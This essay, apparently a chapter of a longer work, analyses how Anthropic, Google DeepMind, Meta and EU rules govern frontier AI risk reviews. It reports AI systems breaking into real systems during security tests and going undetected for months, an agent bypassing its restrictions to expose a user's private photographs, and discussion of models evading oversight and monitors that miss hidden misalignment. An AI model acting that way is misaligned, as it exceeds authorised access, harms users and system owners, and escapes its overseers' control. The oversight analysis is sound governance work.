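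This criticism is hard to answer within Anthropic's own argument. A collective action problem is easier to solve when the parties believe each other's promises, and Anthropic has shown that a company may withdraw its promise when competition makes it hard to keep. But a promise the company did not intend to keep would not have protected anyone.

Anthropic has replaced some of the firm commitments with a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders who had taken part in its reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can push a company to do useful work, but they don't stop it from releasing a model before that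 work is finished.

### What starts a review

Version 3.4 combines a schedule with two kinds of triggered review.

| What starts the review | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | A Risk Report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones | Every three to six months |
| Public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | On release |
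| A finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the finding |

A Risk Report describes the situation as of a *coverage date* no more than 30 days before publication, similar to the fixed cut-off in a drug company's safety report. Without the triggered reviews, a change made just after one coverage date could go unreported for about seven months. The triggers shorten that wait for major new models, but they apply only if Anthropic decides that a model is "significantly" more capable or more dangerous. For an internal model, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that decision, not when employees start using the model.

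Among internal models, the report covers those that could do serious harm by acting against the company's intentions or by speeding up research. These include at least any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each group of models, the report must give the test results, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also disclose safeguards that changed or failed since the last report, explain any internal deployments it approved in that period, and consider whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has since learned. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent of this last requirement.

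The policy still contains capability thresholds, of which there are now four. They cover AI systems that can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, can help well-resourced teams make new ones, are in a position to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, or can automate research. Crossing a threshold no longer triggers a fixed list of controls. Anthropic instead reports how its safeguards compare with the industry recommendations.

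The research threshold shows how hard such thresholds are to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that only the overall pace counts. If human progress slowed and AI made up the difference, that would not cross the threshold, however much the company had come to depend on AI.

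Anthropic defends this by arguing that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not indicate. It had also revised the threshold for new biological weapons six weeks earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading company would move the threshold. He would accept some changes, but he thinks a company should have to make a real sacrifice before it relaxes a rule in response to a pending event. NASA's repeated waivers for the O-rings are a good reason to agree with him. Anthropic at least publishes each new version of the policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can see when a threshold has moved.

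### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other employees then criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer* (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

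They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the *Long-Term Benefit Trust* (LTBT), which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Including the criticism is a useful precaution, since the engineers' objections to Challenger's launch never reached top officials. But the board and the trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. The RSO shares in the decision and so has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but the policy does not specify what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

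If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, the report must compare Anthropic's abilities and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If this argument about marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, both the board and the LTBT must approve the report.

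This is a stronger check than OpenAI's marginal risk clause, which requires a public announcement but no approval from outside management. It also partly addresses the "boiling frog" problem, because Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small. The weak point is that management decides whether the argument was a major one. An executive who wants to avoid asking the trust for approval has a reason to rate the absolute risk as low, since approval is then not required.

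### Checks from outside and below

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions, or, since April 2026, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) demands one. The LTBT must approve the reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work may not have close personal ties to anyone there. They see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about the company.

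The outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the review usually ends after management has decided. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and everyone with ordinary clearance receives a version with few omissions. Before July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to receive the full report. Anthropic narrowed access because some material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or not, to a choice of recipients. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of complaints, including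 those that Anthropic could not substantiate.

About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This audit could confirm that a report came out on time and reached the board, but it need not assess whether the risk was as low as Anthropic reported.

### The February report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3 of the policy in February 2026. The report concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion.

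Anthropic's finding on automated R&D rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR objected to the sample size, the survey's framing and the coarse answer choices, and its own research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Even if all 16 had replied that the model couldn't do their work, as many as 17% of a large staff might have disagreed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could fully automate it.

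METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that it couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. In its review of the sabotage report, METR also found some reassurance in weeks of public use without a major incident. This reasoning was sound in May, but it relied on evidence from after the release, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model. If METR had considered only the evidence Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

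The review was still useful because it showed that Anthropic had supported a correct conclusion with a poor argument, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also recommended larger surveys and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Such evidence will matter more when a model is close to the threshold.

### The August report

The second report appeared on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" for *misalignment*, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

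The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment is close to a safety case. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would affect a model's behaviour widely, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies the probability that the problem exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It supports the estimate with eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly.

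thezvi regards the multiplication as an accounting identity, which is true but of little help when nobody can measure the quantities. He also doubts the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from an unknown, widespread fault. If such a fault exists, the company's monitoring has already missed it, so the monitoring is less likely to stop the damage. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of such a fault and that safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the full damage. If the weakness that hid the fault also lets most of the harm through, so that safeguards stop only 20%, the figure is 0.8%, eight times as much.

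Anthropic concedes some of this, listing hidden abilities as a limitation of the analysis and accepting that several other claims would fail if the first claim were wrong. thezvi would call the overall risk "medium", but he points out that nobody has defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". Readers can tell that Anthropic has become more worried since February, but not by how much.

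The company also asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the misalignment section, with access to confidential documents, internal messages and code. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model finished in 24 minutes. It judged the section an honest account of what Anthropic believed, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified, because a mechanism for keeping certain research data out of training had failed several times. The criticism was useful, but the favourable verdict provides little assurance because Mythos 5 was one of the models whose alignment was in question.

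Anthropic's monitoring had already missed serious misbehaviour. During security tests, its models had broken into real systems on three occasions. According to a letter from members of Congress released by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest case dated from April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A competitor's disclosure had therefore prompted the search, though Anthropic's own monitoring should have done so. Because the search started after the August report's coverage date, the policy did not require the report to take the results into account.

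### Eleven months without filters

The most serious disclosure in the August report concerned biological weapons. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) explains that the ASL-3 classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside firms had vetted these people, often by methods that could not have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have found work at one of these firms.

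A setting meant only for internal use caused the failure. It switched off both the blocking and the log of suspicious conversations, so there were no alerts.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Clubic reports that staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-team conversations and found no clear case of malicious use, only a handful of exchanges that might have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. This is fairly reassuring, though nobody read the conversations that the model did not flag.

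In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outsider and closed the access within 90 minutes.

After these discoveries, Anthropic changed its rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible" and applied the lower confidence to its February verdict too. It also concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought. The classifiers had been off for about nine months when Anthropic published the February report, so the report described safeguards that did not apply to a large group of users. METR's review of the section on automated research could not have revealed this.

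It is unclear whether staff found the gap because of their work on the second report, but the duty to disclose failed safeguards gave Anthropic a fixed occasion to admit it. thezvi had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much, but changed his mind because this one revealed so much that Anthropic could have withheld. He still thought the LTBT should have used its power to request an outside review. In February, an outside reviewer who checked whether the safeguards were running would have been more useful than one who checked the reasoning.

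### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Model 2

The policy played a smaller part in Anthropic's main 2026 release decisions than its length suggests. Mythos Preview was a large advance on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published a separate analysis of the model's risks under version 3 of the policy. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model.

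A rating of "very low" gives no obvious reason to keep a model from the public, so Anthropic must have restricted Mythos Preview largely for other reasons. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, which thezvi finds odd, so it could not have required Anthropic to withhold a model because of its hacking ability.

The analysis influenced what Anthropic was willing to claim. It first wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards and that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In a later version, it claimed only an achievable path to significant improvement, and only for the kinds of misalignment it had already found.

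In June, Anthropic launched its next model in two forms, a choice it attributes to the model's powerful abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is the same model in a different configuration. As with GPT-6 Astra, the decision covered which abilities to offer to whom as well as whether to release the model. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its published assessment, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the detailed section. Seven weeks later, in its August report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

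The policy has no procedure for withdrawing a model already in use. It requires Anthropic to publish analyses and explain past decisions, but it doesn't specify what evidence should lead to a suspension or how quickly the company must act. The reporting cycle therefore offered little guidance when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after its launch.

The August report also revealed Model 2, an internal system that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Before deploying it widely among employees, the company held a review and tried the model in areas with better controls. Stix and colleagues had criticised the absence of this kind of check. thezvi reports that the review was much shorter than a full assessment, consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and relied on tests of earlier versions of the model. Version 3.4 does not require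 such a review before internal use, only an account of the decision afterwards.

Model 2 is also the most relevant to the threshold for automated research. In a test based on problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it found the underlying cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Crossing the automated research threshold would require an outside review only if Anthropic also removed important information from the public report.

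## Release reviews at Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's policy names the two people who approve a Risk Report. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used to name three councils that could approve its response to a dangerous model, but its current policy refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Meta names two executives, one of whom supervises the other. Google DeepMind and Meta each held back a product on safety grounds in 2026, but neither has shown that its review of catastrophic risks was the reason.

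### Google's capability levels and alerts

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a policy that dates from May 2024. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined risks of automated AI research and misalignment. In each area Google defines at least one *Critical Capability Level* (CCL), the minimum ability a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't set a numerical threshold for "severe" harm.

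Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called *Tracked Capability Levels*, for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches the one for stealth when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control. Under this wording, anyone who thinks the model is harmless has to prove it.

Google measures how close a model is to each critical capability level (CCL) with *early warning evaluations*, which it must complete before the model's first release outside the company. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, in case a model crosses the CCL before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the threshold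 was badly set, but Google doesn't promise to tell anyone outside the company about the change.

After each round of further training, staff compare the new version with the last one they fully assessed. Google requires a new assessment only if the model has become materially more capable and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's rule for small updates has a similar condition, but Google at least measures the new version before deciding whether to reassess it. General benchmarks could still miss an improvement in one dangerous skill, so Google may also run short versions of the early warning tests.

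The first threshold for AI research is harder to test in advance, because a model reaches it once Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google therefore looks at its own rate of progress as well as test scores. It argues that outsiders may try harder than its testers to get weapons advice from a model, but nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research. The argument is sound, but Google gets this evidence only after the acceleration has begun, so an early alert matters more here than in the other areas.

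### The safety case and internal use

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google requires a safety case in addition to its usual assessment of residual risk. Google can release the model only after its governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. Reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can do.

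The last of these lets Google consider marginal risk when deciding on a release, but does not require the public announcement that OpenAI promises or the board and trust approval that Anthropic may need. Google could therefore base a release decision on marginal risk without anyone outside the company knowing.

Google requires no special deployment safeguards against employees misusing a model internally, because it considers background checks and access limits sufficient. For risks from AI research and misalignment, however, the governance function must approve any *high-risk internal deployment*, such as using a model to build the company's security systems or to automate AI research, before it starts. Stix and colleagues found written approval requirements of this kind missing across the industry.

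A weakness of the gate is that it applies only to a model that has reached a threshold, and the only fixed deadline for checking this is the first external release. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test earlier. But employees could use a model for months before the assessment that would have triggered the approval requirement. Further development is also exempt from the deployment rules, although the rules on protecting a model's weights still apply. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and Google would probably class such a test as development.

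### From three councils to one "function"

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, gave examples of the bodies that would approve a response plan after an alert: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which of them would make the final decision.

The new governance section in version 3.1 is one paragraph long and names no council. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but calls this section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

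Without the name of a review council, outsiders can't ask who sits on it, whether its members are also responsible for launching the product, or whether it has ever refused a release. The name still matters less than the council's power to refuse, and it may change because large companies reorganise often.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its *model card*, a summary of the model's tests and limits, until mid-April. Google said that the March release was experimental and meant to gather feedback, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

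A late model card doesn't show that the review was late. But the label "experimental" described the product's status rather than how many people could use it, and it did not reduce the risk. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. An experimental product that anyone can use would not obviously qualify. The framework still sets no deadline for publishing the results, so Google could publish late again without violating it.

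Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. The model's first users were vetted security specialists in Google's Fairwind Program. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, said that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before giving access to developers, businesses and consumers. It was also taking part in a voluntary US government scheme for pre-release access to models, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model to hunt security*.

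The limited launch fits the framework, which treats a small, private release as less risky than a public one, but the framework's review may not have led to the decision. Press accounts attribute the decision to Google as a whole and mention no council, safety case or disagreement. A company might also restrict a model with strong hacking skills without any formal procedure.

Google's 217-page safety report on Argon appeared in October, after the first users had begun to get access, but this time they were a vetted group. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomes the report's length but says he found it frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also accuses Google of comparing Argon with whichever older model made it look better. According to the model card, Argon's red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and Google could not rule out that the model had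 reached several of its capability thresholds. Readers who don't know what the launch thresholds were can't judge how reassuring the red-team results are.

### Meta's three stages

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, divides the review into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

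In the first stage, Meta staff set out what they expect a model to do, how they plan to release it and how much computing power it needs. They then choose a *reference class* of similar models from Meta and other developers. Meta tests these models and compares the new one with them during development, so it can run further tests if the new model does unexpectedly better. Publishing the comparison also gives readers some idea of what a score means, which thezvi found lacking in Google's report. The comparison is little help with a danger that the whole class shares and nobody has tested for.

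In the second stage, Meta usually tests the model without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk level, which determines what Meta may do next. The 2026 version changed the consequences of the risk levels.

| Risk level | Current meaning | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Development itself could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or release would uniquely enable one and safeguards could not prevent it | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
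| High | Release could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially | Release | Deploy |

Meta also made the higher ratings easier to reach. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now a substantial contribution is enough. More models should therefore be rated High, but the rating is less of an obstacle than before, because Meta can proceed once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Meta promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't attach to High models, which are less dangerous.

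Some of Meta's tests have numerical limits that outsiders could check. In cybersecurity, a model's risk is rated Moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model that succeeded in only 13% of independent attempts would reach that limit. Meta treats a model that reaches it as High risk, and won't release it, until harder tests are finished.

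The limits on safeguards are less demanding. In an example for biology, Meta would expect a model to refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the dangerous requests in one test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. A model that just met the second limit would give unsafe answers 60% of the time, and if attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twice would succeed 84% of the time. Meta may raise the limit for riskier releases, and it requires strong evidence that safeguards withstand attack. But 40% by itself is far too low to show that a High model has become a moderate one.

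In the third stage, the research and product teams examine the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A central review process can bring in senior decision-makers at any stage. The Chief AI Officer or the Director then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Another part of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The Director also works under the Chief AI Officer, and is therefore in a weak position to block a release that the Chief AI Officer wants. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't give it a vote on individual models.

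Meta also regularly assesses the risks of internal use and may send a summary to the authorities. Unlike Google, it doesn't clearly require approval before employees use a model in high-risk ways.

### When anyone can download the model

Meta adapts its tests to the planned release. If the model will stay on Meta's servers, testers imitate attackers who can send it prompts and try to get round its refusals. If Meta plans to publish the weights, testers must also consider attackers who retrain the model. Meta therefore does its own training of the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. The same model can be rated Moderate as a hosted product and High as a download, so Meta must update its published report when the model moves from one to the other.

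This is the right approach because people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards trained into a model and run it without the company's filters. The safety of an openly released model therefore has to depend mainly on its lacking dangerous abilities, so open release should be the hardest kind to approve.

Meta argues that openness also improves safety, because outsiders can inspect the model and find problems the company missed. Outsiders will often find such problems, but only after the release, when Meta can no longer withdraw the model.

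### The delayed Muse agent

In 2026, Meta delayed the release of Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user. The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* reports that Meta postponed the release in April to make Muse more secure and launched it in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, said the extra work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" of the company's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance.

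A week later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay as evidence that laboratories could slow down on their own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he wrote that Meta had waited "several months" without first asking others to do the same.

The delay is well documented, but all the evidence for its motive comes from Meta. The company has not made clear who ordered it, which requirement Muse failed, or what changed before September. According to The Straits Times, employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and in one case an agent bypassed its restrictions and exposed a user's private photographs. Shah acknowledged that no agent will be free of mistakes, but these were failures of privacy and security, which the delay was supposed to improve.

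The delay is also weak evidence about whether the Advanced AI Scaling Framework works, because that framework deals with catastrophes and the reported faults concern personal data and reliability. The delay more likely came from the separate risk review that Meta requires for every launch. Zuckerberg argued that companies have a natural incentive to fix their agents because nobody wants one that disobeys. That incentive applies to faults that harm the user, but it is much weaker when a model obeys a user who wants help attacking someone else. He also pointed to legal liability, which could deter a company from releasing such a model if courts held the company responsible.

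### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute credited Google with extending its framework to internal deployment, but found it unclear which body at Google could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It recommended a named risk officer and an independent audit. It also recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company instead of afterwards.

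The institute recommended a way to audit Meta's framework. It thought that Meta's whistleblower rules were reasonable as written, but that the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company. An employee who sees the Chief AI Officer overrule a reviewer would have to rely on those rules.

Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a questionnaire that five companies answered, including Google DeepMind and Meta. A company would therefore score badly if its review was careful but unpublished, and might score well for a procedure it doesn't follow. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026,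 before the launches of Argon and Muse and before OpenAI introduced its review for internal deployment.

The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute itself organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. The direct effect is probably small. If the experts weighted every indicator and area equally, this one would be worth at most 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Google DeepMind finished 0.69 points ahead of Meta. The institute's views may have had more influence on its choice of experts and of the other indicators. But its criticism of Google's decision-making doesn't depend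 on the grades, because anyone can check whether version 3.1 names the body that decides.

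## Laws, codes and pledges on company risk reviews

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each wrote the rules for their own release reviews, and all four have since revised them. Governments have now added rules that the companies can't change. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to do it. California, New York and Illinois also have rules. Most of these duties are procedural. A company must hold, record and report a review, but it still decides how much risk is acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model, but as far as is publicly known, it has only asked questions.

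### The European review cycle

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced abilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out how developers can meet these duties. They expected the code's safety and security chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

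A company that signs the Code first writes a framework that describes its tests, its limits on risk, the safeguards required at each limit and the people responsible. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which gives it a reason to build safeguards in advance. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. Within five business days of approving it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

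During development, the company runs quick tests at *trigger points* set in advance, such as a given amount of computing power, the end of a training stage or wider access to the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests testing at every doubling of effective compute, after each round of later training, and before new teams get access, the model receives new tools or it runs significant internal operations. Several of these points come before internal use, where company reviews have been weakest.

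OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets the Code and California's law. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a public document about specific legal duties and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework says risk assessments "may" take place during development, which looks weaker than the Code, under which signatories "will" test throughout a model's life. But OpenAI may have meant only the full assessment, which the Code doesn't require at every stage.

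The rules have already widened OpenAI's review in one respect. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Before placing a model on the market, the company carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers they expect. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests, whereas OpenAI's staff reportedly had less than a week to test GPT-4o.

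Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company may go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed or that was on the market before the Code appeared.

The second exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase risk. The company must leave a safety margin for measurement error. This exception saves pointless work on minor versions, but it could bring back the "boiling frog" problem if each model in a series serves as the reference for the next, and the Code does not clearly limit the length of such a series.

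### What reopens a review

The finished assessment goes into a *Model Report*, where the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, state what would make that justification fail, and describe how it reached the decision. The second requirement means the company has to specify in advance some of the events that will reopen the review. Samwald and colleagues combine these events with reviews at fixed intervals.

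| What starts the work | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point during development | Run quick tests | At the point set in the framework |
| Placing a model on the market | Complete a full assessment and a Model Report | Before the release |
| A deliberate change that undermines the case for release | Repeat the assessment and update the report | Before the change reaches the market |
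| Another event that undermines it, such as a serious incident | Repeat the assessment and update the report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| The calendar, for its most capable models | Update the report | At least every six months |
| The calendar, for the framework | Check that it is adequate and that staff have followed it | At least every 12 months |

A change in a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave, can reopen the review even if its abilities stay the same. This trigger is broader than OpenAI's rule for small updates, which depends on an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It still might not have applied to the GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering, because a change counts only if it undermines the case that *systemic* risk is acceptable.

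A company can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it as the company's most capable model within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe. The exception for unchanged models resembles the longer reporting intervals for established medicines. It is less convincing for AI, since users can discover new ways to draw dangerous abilities out of an unchanged model. The Code partly addresses this by treating better test methods as a reason to reopen the assessment, but this depends on someone at the company noticing them.

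Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. One of Anthropic's models broke into a real system in April 2026 and nobody noticed for about three months, so a five-day deadline would not have revealed that breach any sooner.

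### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and it must also strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company bears the burden of proof and must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in the model's abilities and safeguards that fail.

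But the company writes the criteria. They must include measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached, and the company must explain why they keep the overall risk acceptable. A developer with lax criteria could follow every step and release a model that a developer with stricter criteria would hold back. METR wrote its example framework mainly to follow the Code, but warns that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

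The AI Office receives the Model Report, but a company can launch its model without the office's approval of the report. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the office sees the complete test results.

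Part of the Code also uses marginal risk, in that a company need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is one of the better uses of the idea, because a thief would gain little from such a model. As open models improve, though, the exemption will cover more capable systems, even if releasing those open models was unwise.

The Code is stricter about who checks the people reviewing risks. It separates the jobs of overseeing risk management, running it, monitoring it, and assuring the board that it works. A company can satisfy this part by giving the monitoring job to a senior executive who has no responsibility for research or products, and oversight to a board committee or another independent body. The independent technical authority proposed for NASA had a similar aim. Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function" does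 not show outsiders that the jobs are separate, but the AI Office sees the unredacted framework and can ask who holds each one.

The Model Report could also reveal when leaders overrule their reviewers, because it must explain how the company made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The Code doesn't explicitly require the company to report internal dissent, but adding that requirement would take very little effort.

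### What the Commission can enforce

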